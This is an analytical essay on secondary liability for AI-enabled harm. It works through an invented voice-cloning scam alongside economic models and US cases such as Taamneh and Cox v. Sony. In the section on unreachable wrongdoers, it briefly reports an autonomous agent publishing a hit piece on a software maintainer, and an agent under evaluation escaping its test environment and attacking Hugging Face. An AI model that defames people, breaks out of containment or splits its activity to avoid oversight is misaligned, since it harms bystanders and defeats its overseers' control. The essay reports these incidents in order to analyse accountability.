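# Holding Reachable Intermediaries Liable for AI Harm When the Wrongdoer Is Out of Reach

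## Who is out of reach, and who is left to answer

Courts normally hold people responsible for the harm they cause. This fails when the wrongdoer can't be found, lives outside the court's jurisdiction, or has no money to pay. Judges, regulators and legislators then often turn to someone within reach who played a part in the events. Responsibility for helping with another person's wrong, or for failing to stop it, is called secondary liability. It is much older than computing. In 1929, a US appeals court held a dance hall owner liable for copyrighted music that a hired orchestra played there.

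Artificial intelligence often raises this question because a person who does harm with it seldom owns everything the harm requires. Other parties usually train the model, own the computers, and carry the payments and phone calls. The *primary wrongdoer* is the person or firm whose own act causes the harm, and an *intermediary* is a party that supplies something the primary wrongdoer uses. A primary wrongdoer is *out of reach* when unidentified, beyond a court's jurisdiction or enforcement, or unable to pay. Online platforms are the familiar example of intermediaries. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, the law professors Spier and Van Loo (2025) describe merchants who sell dangerous goods and anonymous users who circulate deepfakes through platforms that almost entirely escape liability in the United States. They think economics does not justify this immunity.

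This section and later ones use an invented case. An unidentified group outside the United States downloads an open-weight speech model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and alter without the developer's involvement. The group retrains it to imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording and removes the developer's watermark. It rents processors from an American cloud company under a false business name. Through an app store, it sells Larkvoice, an app advertised as a way to preserve the voices of one's family, which sends the group users' recordings and contact lists. A clip in which a cloned newsreader recommends the app spreads mostly because ordinary people repost it. Ruth, a retired teacher in Ohio, then gets a call from what sounds like her grandson, in jail and needing bail, and pays $9,000 by card on a web page. The call comes through a domestic phone carrier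 that sold the group a block of American numbers. Four hundred people lose an average of $9,000 each, or $3.6 million in total. The carrier earns about $2,000 from the group.

Real cases are similar. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports on one such call, and *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (Gil, 2026) describes criminal networks that target victims worldwide from scam centres in Southeast Asia.

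### Ways of being out of reach

Before a civil court can make the group pay Ruth, she has to serve them with papers, so that they know of the suit and can defend it. The court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over these particular defendants and usually rests on some connection between them and the place where the court sits. In US law, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits that jurisdiction, and *Accuracy and Adjudication* traces the limit to the coercive power that a court exercises over whoever has to appear there. Finally, once Ruth has a judgment, the group must have property that an officer can seize. The group can defeat her at any of these points, and it matters at which point they do so.

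If the plaintiff does not know who the wrongdoers are, she has nobody to serve. American courts let a plaintiff sue a "John Doe" and then subpoena companies for records that might supply the name. In the Larkvoice case, the cloud company's records contain a false business name, and the search may well end there. Anonymity is the only barrier to reaching a wrongdoer that an intermediary can remove just by checking customers' identities when they sign up.

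Identifying wrongdoers may not help much if they are abroad. National Review's *DOJ Charges Two Chinese Nationals in Overseas Cryptocurrency Scam* concerns two men whom US prosecutors accuse of running a scam compound in Burma. The prosecutors had enough evidence to charge them, but a trial depended on extradition, which American officials were still seeking. Such obstacles can disappear quickly, however. According to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), the FBI, the Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security together broke up at least nine scam centres in April 2026, and three of the people arrested in Dubai already faced charges in California. Whether a wrongdoer is out of reach depends on diplomacy as well as law, and may change from one year to the next.

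A defendant can also lose in court and carry on. Each country's courts decide whether to enforce foreign judgments, and they sometimes refuse. Since 2010, for example, a US statute has required American courts to reject foreign defamation judgments that would not stand under the First Amendment. Interim orders can also be hard to enforce abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Civil Contempt Orders Against Non-Parties in Parallel Proceedings* recounts a dispute between Fox and a Mexican licensee, MDM. In August 2025 a New York judge ordered MDM to stop certain uses of Fox's trademarks and to drop its legal action in Mexico, but MDM went back to the Mexican court anyway. Within weeks, Fox turned to parties the New York court could reach, asking the judge to hold other companies in contempt as well, including a Delaware firm that ran the business with MDM.

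An insolvent wrongdoer is out of reach in a different way. If one of the Larkvoice group lived in Ohio and had spent the money, Ruth could serve him, sue him and win, but there would be nothing to seize. Economists call such a person judgment-proof, a term that also covers people whose assets no court can reach. A prosecutor could still threaten the insolvent defendant with prison, and a judge could still order him to stop, but Ruth would not recover her $9,000.

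The newest variety is an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over long stretches, with no traceable owner. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a Python charting library. The maintainer wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator came forward about six days later, but only anonymously, and had switched among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The maintainer put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an agent. An agent has no legal personality and no assets, so a defamation claim must be brought against the human behind it, but the victim could neither name that human nor be sure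 what the human had done. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes harder cases, in which the owner dies while the agent keeps running, or hides behind shell companies or a decentralised network.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, think that investigators can already trace an individual incident by combining platform records, server logs, payments and subpoenas, but that it is difficult to do this at the speed and volume at which agents operate. Their leading example involves two companies that any American court could reach. In 2026 an agent under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face saw the intrusion and contained it, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation, but nothing in the attack traffic linked the two. The companies learned what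 had happened when their investigations met.

### The Concord prosecution

The United States has tried to prosecute a defendant it could identify but could not punish. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russian nationals and three companies over the use of fake social media accounts to influence the 2016 presidential election. One of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting, was accused of funding the operation. Alone among the defendants, it hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and fought the case for two years.

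Concord appeared in court but remained out of reach. Prosecutors complained that the company used its rights as a defendant to learn how the government detects foreign interference, while ignoring obligations that did not suit it, including subpoenas. Their motion to dismiss, as reported in Courthouse News' *Feds Move to Drop Charges Against Russian Firm Filed in Mueller Probe*, described an "ephemeral presence and immunity to just punishment". A defendant who ignores a subpoena normally risks fines or jail for contempt, but Concord had no property or officers in the United States. On 16 March 2020, weeks before the trial date, the Justice Department asked to drop the charge because Concord had "no exposure to meaningful punishment" if convicted (quoted in Jurecic, 2020, *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*). The judge agreed the same day. Her order, reproduced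 in emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War Against DOJ* (2020), dismissed the charge with prejudice, which means prosecutors cannot bring it again.

Hinck and Maurer (2020) pointed out in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* that a late decision to classify some of the evidence had also weakened the government's case. They studied 24 American cases against hackers linked to foreign governments and thought that such charges are worth bringing even when a conviction is unlikely, because they publicly attribute an attack, prepare the ground for sanctions and occasionally lead to an arrest. Those benefits go to a government and would do little for Ruth, who wants her money back and the calls to stop. In the Russian affair, the parties within reach of a court were the platforms that had carried the posts. Spier and Van Loo list the affair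 among the incidents for which platforms avoided liability.

### What each link in the chain can see and stop

The Larkvoice group needed help from at least eight kinds of party, and most of that help was unwitting. The main limit on what such parties know is that a company can see the firms it has contracts with, but little beyond them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term it borrows from Cobbe and colleagues.

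The chip seller is furthest from Ruth. It knows who bought its processors and where it shipped them, and the buyer here was a respectable cloud company. It can refuse a sale, but it usually cannot recall a chip or tell what someone is running on it.

The cloud company dealt with the group directly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a company has billing details and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these it can probably work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used. It cannot check what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and files, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to make such checks impossible. *Governing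 Through the Cloud* also focuses on very large training runs, whereas copying voices takes so little computing that the group's account would look like thousands of others. Although the company knows little about what the group is doing, it can close the account in minutes. The group can then rent elsewhere.

A developer's position depends on how it released the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log every request and tie it to an account. Chocron and colleagues explain that such a developer still sees only the text or sound that passes through its service. It does not see the phone call that follows, and the victim who receives the call cannot see which account was used. The Larkvoice group avoided this logging by running its own copy. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer cannot see or stop what is done with that copy. Microsoft (2025) released an open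 speech model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025 and announced on 5 September that it had removed the code after discovering misuse. A re-uploaded copy was still available on Hugging Face in 2026, under terms that forbid imitating a real person's voice without recorded consent. A site that hosts models can delete such a file and close the uploader's account, but it has no control over copies on other sites or private machines.

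The parties closer to the victims know more about the conduct and less about the technology. The app store has reviewed the app, holds the seller's account details and reads users' complaints. It can remove Larkvoice and withhold the proceeds. The card processor sees where the money goes and how many customers dispute their charges, which is about the best warning of fraud there is. It may be able to reverse Ruth's payment. The carrier sees the phone numbers, the volume of calls and how long they last. It does not normally listen to calls, so it cannot know that the grandson's voice is synthetic, but it can disconnect the numbers. The people who reposted the newsreader clip saw only the clip, but they can take down their own posts.

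*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this scattering of knowledge across the AI supply chain as a problem for anyone trying to allocate responsibility, because developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the failings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes dividing a system into layers and holding whoever controls each layer responsible for its failures. That works for accidents but helps less with Larkvoice, where every layer did what it was built to do. The processors computed, the call connected and the card payment cleared. Holding the cloud company or the carrier liable for Ruth's loss would therefore require a reason other than a fault in its own layer, such as what it knew about its customer or what it could have checked at little expense.

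### What a court or regulator can demand

"Holding an intermediary liable" can mean several things, which differ considerably in cost and in what they do for the victim. The table shows what each would mean for the phone carrier.

| Burden | What it would mean for the carrier | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Paying the victims' losses, up to $3.6 million | The victims |
| Court order to cut off service | Disconnecting the group's numbers, with penalties for disobeying | Nobody, if the carrier obeys |
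| Regulatory duty | Verifying every business that buys numbers, keeping records and refusing risky customers (know-your-customer checks) | Nobody; the carrier bears the cost |
| Fine | Paying a sum that a statute or regulator sets, whatever Ruth lost | Usually the public treasury |
| Criminal charge | Defending a prosecution; on conviction, fines for the company or prison for its managers | Mostly the treasury, sometimes victims through restitution |

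A criminal charge is the hardest of these to prove, because a prosecutor generally has to show that the company meant to help the crime. But it can be costly even without a conviction. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two American delivery companies that faced similar allegations about shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. UPS settled for $40 million, while FedEx went to trial and the government dropped the case after four days.

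A court can order an intermediary to cut off service to a wrongdoer without finding that the intermediary did anything wrong. When Gucci sued people it accused of selling counterfeits online, a New York court ordered Bank of China, which was not a defendant, to freeze their accounts and hand over records. Nobody had to prove that the bank had counterfeited anything. The bank resisted, and the court held it in contempt and imposed penalties. In *Gucci v. Bank of China* (2014), the Second Circuit reversed the contempt finding and sent the matter back for the lower court to consider whether it had jurisdiction over the bank for this purpose. The bank's New York branch did not settle that question, and an American office may not settle it for a foreign cloud company or app store.

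The table also mixes two separate ideas, a duty to act and liability for the harm. Suppose the carrier must verify its customers and does so properly, but the group gets through with excellent forgeries and Ruth loses her money. The carrier has done its duty and owes her nothing, but under strict liability, which does not depend on fault or knowledge, it would owe her $9,000. If the carrier instead skips the check and the customer turns out to be honest, a regulator may fine it for breaking its duty, but there is no harm for anyone to sue over. Under negligence, the most common ground for damages, the carrier pays for a loss only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure helped to cause the loss.

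A carrier can predict the cost of a duty to take set steps, and that cost does not rise with the number of victims. Liability for the harm could cost it $3.6 million on $2,000 of revenue, and it might well respond by no longer selling numbers to small foreign businesses, including honest ones. But a company that owes only a list of steps has little reason to do anything else, even when its own staff can see that four hundred elderly people have just received nearly identical calls. Legislators sometimes combine the two approaches in a safe harbour, a rule that frees an intermediary from liability for the harm if it meets stated conditions. The carrier would then owe Ruth nothing if it had verified its customers and disconnected fraudulent numbers when notified, but could face her claim for the full $9,000 if it had done neither.

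## The economic case for charging the intermediary

If Ruth sued the phone carrier, she would mainly want her $9,000 back. Economists who write about liability mostly ask instead how the prospect of paying damages changes what people do beforehand. It doesn't change what the Larkvoice group does, so the economic case for charging someone else depends on whether that party can prevent the harm, and at what cost.

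### Why a wrongdoer who cannot pay takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that may cause more harm than they can pay for. An injurer spends x on care, and an accident that causes a loss of L happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But an injurer whose assets y are smaller than L can lose at most y. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer therefore minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

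Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It saves $5,000 in expected harm, so it is worth taking. But under strict liability, an owner with only $30,000 to lose saves just $1,500 by taking it, and so skips it. A negligence rule works better because an owner who takes the precaution owes nothing. Skipping it means a 10% chance of losing $30,000, an expected cost of $3,000, so the owner pays the $2,500. An owner with less than $25,000 would skip it under either rule. Shavell proved the general result that negligence reduces the problem but does not eliminate it for the poorest injurers.

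Lack of assets also leads people into activities they should avoid altogether. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such firms are also reluctant to insure themselves. If an owner with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Larkvoice is an extreme case, since no court can reach any of the group's assets and harm is its whole business. The accident model describes small AI companies better. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to start-ups that sell legal help from AI systems. Many of these start-ups have little money and so probably disregard part of the damage they could do to their users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) likewise describes the firms that modify other companies'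 models as numerous and often short of resources. Some of these firms are intermediaries themselves, and holding an intermediary liable achieves very little when it, like the wrongdoer, has no money to pay damages.

Shavell considered the possible remedies: compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, criminal punishment, and extending liability to parties connected to the injurer. Most of them require the injurer to be within reach, since nobody can make an unidentified group abroad buy insurance or go to prison. Regulation and extended liability can still work if they apply to someone else, but extended liability reduces risk only to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct.

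Compensation requires only a payer with enough assets. But it is a weak reason to choose the carrier in particular because, as Shavell pointed out, victims' own insurance or a public fund could also pay. A fund could return Ruth's $9,000 without anyone deciding whether the carrier should have acted differently.

### When a third party can enforce the law

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who do not chiefly commit or benefit from misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions for such liability. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. The third party must have too little incentive to step in on its own. The third party must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer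 could turn to other suppliers. Finally, the law must be able to induce the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Whether penalties can deter misuse depends on the user, and it makes no difference whether the intermediary is an AI host or a model developer. Penalties can't deter the Larkvoice group, but they can deter an Ohio student who clones a classmate's voice from an account in his own name. In the student's case, the host or developer need only identify him to the court.

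In this example, the host is the cloud company that rents processors to the group. It has little reason to intervene, since the group pays its bills and Ruth is not a customer. A developer has more reputation at stake, and Microsoft's quick removal of its VibeVoice code suggests that reputation has some influence. But reputation protects Ruth only if someone can trace the grandson's voice to a particular model, and the group had removed the watermark.

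Both candidates, the cloud company and the model developer, do worst on reliable prevention. If the cloud company closes the account, the group can rent elsewhere. Prevention would be more reliable if the training run were so large that only a few companies could host it, or if every provider had the same duty. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can shut the group out, but the group will then download a different model. If a developer publishes its weights, liability could affect only whether it publishes them and in what form.

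To detect misuse, the host can cheaply check a business registration, which might have exposed the group's false name. Anything more would mean looking through files that honest customers also want to keep private. The developer with its own servers has logs, but a request to copy an old man's voice looks much the same whether it comes from his family or from a scammer. The developer of the downloaded copy has nothing to inspect.

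On these tests, the case for making the cloud company verify its customers is reasonable, but the case for making it, or the developer of an open-weight model, pay for all the resulting harm is much weaker. American courts have accepted a similar limit in product liability. Spier and Van Loo recount that economically minded scholars in the 1980s criticised holding sellers strictly liable for harm they could not have prevented, and that judges then made exceptions, including one for prescription drugs in New Jersey in 1984.

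### How much the platform should pay

Kraakman's conditions help to choose an intermediary but do not set the amount of its liability. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) does so with a model of a platform that brings together firms and users. Some firms are harmful (type b) and the rest are safe (type g), and each firm knows its own type. An interaction with a user brings a firm a gross benefit of α_b or α_g and, with probability θ_b or θ_g, causes an injury that costs d. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction and injure people more often. The expected harm from their interactions exceeds the benefit (θ_b × d > α_b), while the reverse is true for safe firms.

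The platform first announces a price per interaction, p, and an auditing effort, e, which is the probability that it will detect any given harmful firm. Firms then decide whether to join. The platform audits, removes the harmful firms it detects, and lets the others interact with users. If someone is hurt, a court orders the firm to pay w_s and the platform to pay w_p, together no more than d. When the firm is out of reach, w_s is zero.

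The platform thus has two ways to keep harmful firms out, a high price and an audit. A firm will pay up to its benefit minus its expected damages, α − θw_s. The two types will pay the same amount when firm liability equals

ŵ = (α_b − α_g)/(θ_b − θ_g).

As the price rises, harmful firms leave first if w_s is above ŵ, but safe firms leave first if it is below ŵ, and then pricing cannot help. The Larkvoice group made so much from its phone numbers that any price high enough to deter it would have been more than an honest business could afford.

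Suppose d = 100, θ_b = 0.5, θ_g = 0.1, α_b = 30 and α_g = 20, and the firms are out of reach, so w_s = 0. Then ŵ = 10/0.4 = 25, which is above w_s. Harmful firms would pay up to 30 and safe firms up to 20. The platform charges 20, which takes a safe firm's entire gain and leaves a harmful firm with 10.

Each interaction with a harmful firm now earns the platform 20 and costs it 0.5 × w_p in expected damages. As long as w_p is 40 or less, the platform does not lose money on harmful firms and has no reason to look for them. For society, the interaction brings 30 and does 50 of expected harm, so blocking it is worth 20. Blocking it is worth 0.5w_p − 20 to the platform. The two are equal when w_p is 80. Hua and Spier's general formula for w_s at or below ŵ gives the same answer:

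w_p* = d − w_s − (1 − θ_g/θ_b)(ŵ − w_s) = 100 − 0 − 0.8 × 25 = 80.

The table shows how the platform responds to other amounts. For the last column, suppose that a tenth of the firms are harmful and the marginal cost of auditing is e/(1 − e), so detecting the last few harmful firms becomes extremely expensive.

| Platform liability, w_p | Platform's profit per interaction with a harmful firm | Share of harmful firms detected |
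|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | None |
| 40 | 0 | None |
| 60 | −10 | 50% |
| 80 | −20 | 67% (the optimum) |
| 100 | −30 | 75% |
| 140 | −50 | 83% |

Liability for the full harm of 100 is too high because the platform ignores what a harmful firm loses by being blocked. Blocking the firm costs the platform its fee of 20 and costs the firm the 10 it would have kept. At full liability, the platform would therefore spend up to 30 to prevent an interaction whose net cost to society is only 20. Lowering liability by 20 lowers expected damages by 10, which exactly corrects for the firm's loss.

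The platform's optimal liability changes if the firm can pay some of the damages. As w_s rises from 0 to 25, that liability falls slightly, from 80 to 75. At w_s = 50, safe firms would pay the platform 15 and harmful firms no more than 5, so the platform does best to charge 15. That price keeps harmful firms out, and the platform needs no liability of its own. If a tenth of firms are harmful and w_s is between 25 and about 29, a high price would still keep them out, but the platform earns more by charging less and admitting everyone. Some platform liability corrects this too. None of this applies when the wrongdoer is wholly out of reach, so Larkvoice must rely on the audit to keep harmful firms out.

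In Hua and Spier's model, a blocked firm has no rival platform to move to, so the model often overstates the value of blocking. Suppose half the blocked firms do the same thing through a host beyond the court's reach. Blocking a firm is then worth 10 instead of 20, and the optimal liability falls from 80 to 60. If all of them move, auditing achieves nothing, and any liability above 40 leads to wasted effort. In an extension with two competing platforms, Hua and Spier found that liability can still help, but that the best amount may be lower than for a monopoly.

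### Leaving out the wrongdoer's gains

The discount from 100 to 80 exists because Hua and Spier weigh everyone's gains equally, including those of harmful firms. Equal weight is reasonable for a company selling cheap phone chargers that sometimes catch fire, because its low production costs are a real saving, but it is hard to accept for Larkvoice, whose gain is Ruth's money.

If the 10 that the wrongdoer keeps no longer counts, blocking an interaction is worth 30 to society, and the platform's optimal liability rises to 100, which eliminates the discount. One could also leave out the platform's fee of 20, on the ground that the group pays it out of stolen money. Blocking is then worth the full 50 of expected harm, and the optimal liability is 140. This is more than the victim lost, so it would be punitive damages, which the basic model excludes. Hua and Spier say their main results still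 hold with such damages if they are not too large. At 140, the platform earns only 6 on each safe interaction and loses 50 on each harmful one that it misses. If more than about one firm in nine were harmful, the platform would lose money unless its audits worked well, and it might close.

I would not read much into the particular figures. The useful result is that a court or legislature has to separate careless sellers from outright criminals before it can decide whether an intermediary should pay for all the harm or only part of it.

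### Customers and bystanders

Lawmakers have often left platforms alone on the theory that a dangerous platform will lose its customers. Spier and Van Loo object that many victims are not customers and have no business to take elsewhere, so a platform has no financial reason to avoid harming them. Ruth never used the app store or rented a processor, and she would be no safer if the store lost every customer who cares about being scammed. Spier and Van Loo add that many bad actors are judgment-proof, that platforms make money from activity of any kind, and that automated monitoring has made prevention more feasible. They conclude that economics often supports greater liability, though not for every harm that passes through a platform.

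People who bought the Larkvoice app and uploaded their relatives' recordings are in a different position, because they chose to deal with the seller. Hua and Spier analysed this case in a second version of their model, where users can refuse to buy. Buyers who expect harm pay less, so sellers can pay the platform less. The platform therefore loses money from a bad reputation even if no court holds it liable. With the same numbers, if buyers can see how much auditing the platform does and take half the harm into account, the optimal liability falls from 80 to 60. If they take four-fifths of the harm into account, the optimal liability is zero. If they take more than that into account, the platform audits too much even without liability.

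This depends heavily on buyers being able to observe the audits, and they seldom can. If they cannot, the optimum in the example is about 74 even when buyers take all of the harm into account. A platform can then cut its auditing and keep the savings, because buyers still pay a price based on the auditing they expected.

Many products can hurt bystanders as well as buyers. A hoverboard battery that starts a fire, for example, can injure the buyer's neighbours. In 2021 a California court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the customer. Hua and Spier report that the court reasoned that Amazon was "well situated to take cost-effective measures to minimize the social costs of accidents". This reasoning is very close to the economists' argument, although the case involved a physical product and a company that had taken part in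 its sale.

### Results that point the other way

In Hua and Spier's main model, firms are harmful or safe from the start, but liability may work differently when sellers can choose how safe to be. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a platform that decides how to divide liability between itself and its sellers. The platform takes none, because sellers invest less in safety when it shares their liability. A law that makes the platform take a share can leave consumers better or worse off. It is more likely to help them when the platform has weak market power or faces competition, and less likely when the platform sells its own goods or its sellers are judgment-proof.

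The finding on judgment-proof sellers seems to weaken the argument so far, since they are the main reason for turning to the platform. But Zennyo also found that if the platform can invest in screening out such sellers, mandated liability encourages that investment and the benefits grow. As in Hua and Spier's model, the case for holding the platform liable is stronger if it can identify bad sellers and keep them out. An app store that could not distinguish Larkvoice from an honest app for preserving family voices would be a poor candidate for liability.

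An intermediary could be made to pay for every harm (strict liability) or only when it has been careless (negligence). Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, found that both rules lead platforms to take the right precautions but affect how many people use them. If consumers pay for the service and the victims are bystanders, more people join under negligence, because strict liability adds the expected damages to the price. That may not be an advantage, since more users also mean more harm to bystanders. If the service is free and the victims are its own users, more people join under strict liability, because the damages they might receive work like a rebate on a price that cannot fall below zero. In the other two combinations, equal numbers join under either rule, so the choice would not affect how many people use a speech model that is free to use and whose victims are bystanders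 like Ruth.

Whether liability depends on fault might still matter for auditing. In the worked example, a court could make the platform pay the full 100 only if its audits were not good enough to detect 67% of harmful firms. The platform would then audit to that level, avoiding the excessive auditing that strict liability for the full 100 would cause. But the court would have to know that 67% was the right level. Under strict liability at 80, the platform finds that level itself, though somebody still has to work out the 80.

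The objection that worries me most is over-removal, in which an intermediary blocks lawful content or customers to avoid the risk of liability. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, whose 2002 article on internet service providers Hua and Spier cite, argued that an intermediary collects only a small part of what a lawful customer gains from its service. If it must pay for harm in full, it will therefore turn away customers whom society would want it to keep.

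Suppose the platform in the worked example can collect only 5 per interaction instead of 20, perhaps because it relies on advertising. Each interaction with a safe firm still creates a benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 10. But at the supposedly optimal liability of 80, the platform expects to pay 8 in damages for each of these interactions. It therefore loses 3 on each one and does best to turn everyone away.

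Hua and Spier reach nearly the opposite conclusion when they allow for audits that remove safe firms by mistake. Their platform then audits less, and the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because the platform charges safe firms everything they gain and so loses the full fee with each mistaken removal. Real intermediaries vary in how much of their users' gains they collect. A card processor takes a small percentage of each sale. A developer that gives away its weights may collect nothing from the thousands of people who use them lawfully, and even a small expected liability could persuade it to stop releasing them. Spier and Van Loo concede that formal economic work has yet to emphasise the chilling of innovation, although no economic consideration has influenced policymakers more.

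*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the objection much further. To encourage developers to join a system of private oversight, it proposes protecting those that do from tort claims over their users' misuse. They would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection laws, and a weaker version would give them only a presumption that a plaintiff could rebut. In the worked example, a complete shield sets w_p at zero, well below the 40 at which the platform begins to look for harmful firms. Any monitoring beyond what a developer already wanted to do would depend on the conditions of membership and on someone's willingness to expel developers that ignored them.

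## When helping a wrongdoer becomes a wrong: intent, knowledge and notice

A judge hearing Ruth's claim against the phone carrier would first ask whether the carrier meant to help the Larkvoice group, whether it knew what the group was doing, and how it reacted when told. Each question is a legal test for connecting an intermediary to another person's act, and the tests can lead to very different results on the same facts.

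Suppose the calls go on for eight weeks. After 40 victims have paid, an engineer at the carrier notices that one customer is placing hundreds of short calls a day to elderly people, and tells a colleague it must be a scam. After 100 victims have paid, a bank writes to the carrier, lists the numbers and asks it to disconnect them. The table shows what the carrier would owe under each test if it had to cover every loss after it met that test, at $9,000 a victim.

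| What happens | Intent | Knowledge | Failure to act after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier ignores both the engineer and the bank | Nothing | $3.24 million | $2.7 million |
| It ignores the engineer but disconnects the numbers when the bank writes | Nothing | $540,000 | Nothing |
| The engineer never looks, and the carrier ignores the bank | Nothing | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| The engineer never looks, and nobody writes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

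The intent column would change only if the carrier had set out to help, for example by advertising numbers that get past banks' fraud filters. The carrier might then owe the full $3.6 million. A drawback of the knowledge test is that a carrier with an alert engineer can owe more than a carrier where nobody looks. A notice rule avoids this, but it works only if an outsider spots the scam, works out which company to notify and does so in time. California has adopted a notice rule for companies that supply nudify services, the websites and apps that make fake nude images of real people.

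The app store or the cloud company could also act on such a letter, but the developer of the open-weight speech model could not. Like the carrier and every other supplier in the chain, the developer does know that some people will misuse its product. Much of the American litigation has been about whether this general knowledge is enough.

### What Section 230 blocks

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields some American defendants before courts reach these tests. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. Since the 1997 appeals court ruling in *Zeran v. America Online*, courts have generally applied this even when a company knew that a post was unlawful and left it up. The statute does not protect anyone who helped to create the material, and it has other exceptions, including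 federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims.

In the Larkvoice case, Section 230 would probably defeat a claim against the people who reposted the newsreader clip, because it covers users as well as companies. The app store could invoke it for the app's description, which the group wrote, but less easily for its handling of the money. Section 230 is unlikely to help the cloud company or the carrier, because Ruth would be suing them for supplying processors and phone numbers to a criminal, which isn't publishing. Whether it covers words or sounds that a model generates is a separate dispute.

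### Aiding and abetting after Taamneh

Without Section 230, Ruth would still have to show that the carrier aided the fraud. The leading modern case on aiding a wrong is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism statute. According to *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, they alleged that the group used the platforms and that the companies did little to prevent it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the statute requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong.

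The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) describes the Court's test as a sliding scale. Assistance must be both knowing and substantial, and the less a plaintiff can show of one, the more she needs of the other. Failing to act is particularly weak evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* reports that, on the same day, the Court declined to rule on the scope of Section 230 in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, because the reasoning in *Taamneh* largely resolved that case.

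Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, and the makers, who sold through independent distributors, did not know which dealers supplied the cartels.

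Ruth's case against the carrier is stronger than either of these. The carrier dealt with the group directly, the calls came from a single block of numbers, and its engineer had picked out this customer. Her case against the developer looks much more like Mexico's. But state law would govern a fraud claim, and state courts can define aiding and abetting more broadly or narrowly than the Supreme Court did for a federal statute.

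### Cox v. Sony

The most recent of these decisions involved Cox Communications, which provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to detect people sharing songs illegally and trace them to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned subscribers after a second notice, then temporarily suspended their service, and considered terminating it after 13 notices. In that period, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

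A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit rejected one of the two grounds for the verdict, vicarious liability, which requires a defendant to profit directly from the infringement, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. An app store that takes a percentage of each sale would find it harder to use that defence if an app it sold infringed someone's copyright. The appeals court upheld the other ground, contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving accounts it knew were being used to infringe. It also sent the case back for a new calculation of damages, so the $1 billion award no longer stood when the Supreme Court took up the remaining ground.

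On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that contributory liability requires intent, so a provider must have meant its customers to infringe copyright with what it sold them. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as Grokster did by promoting its file-sharing software for piracy, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has such lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy.

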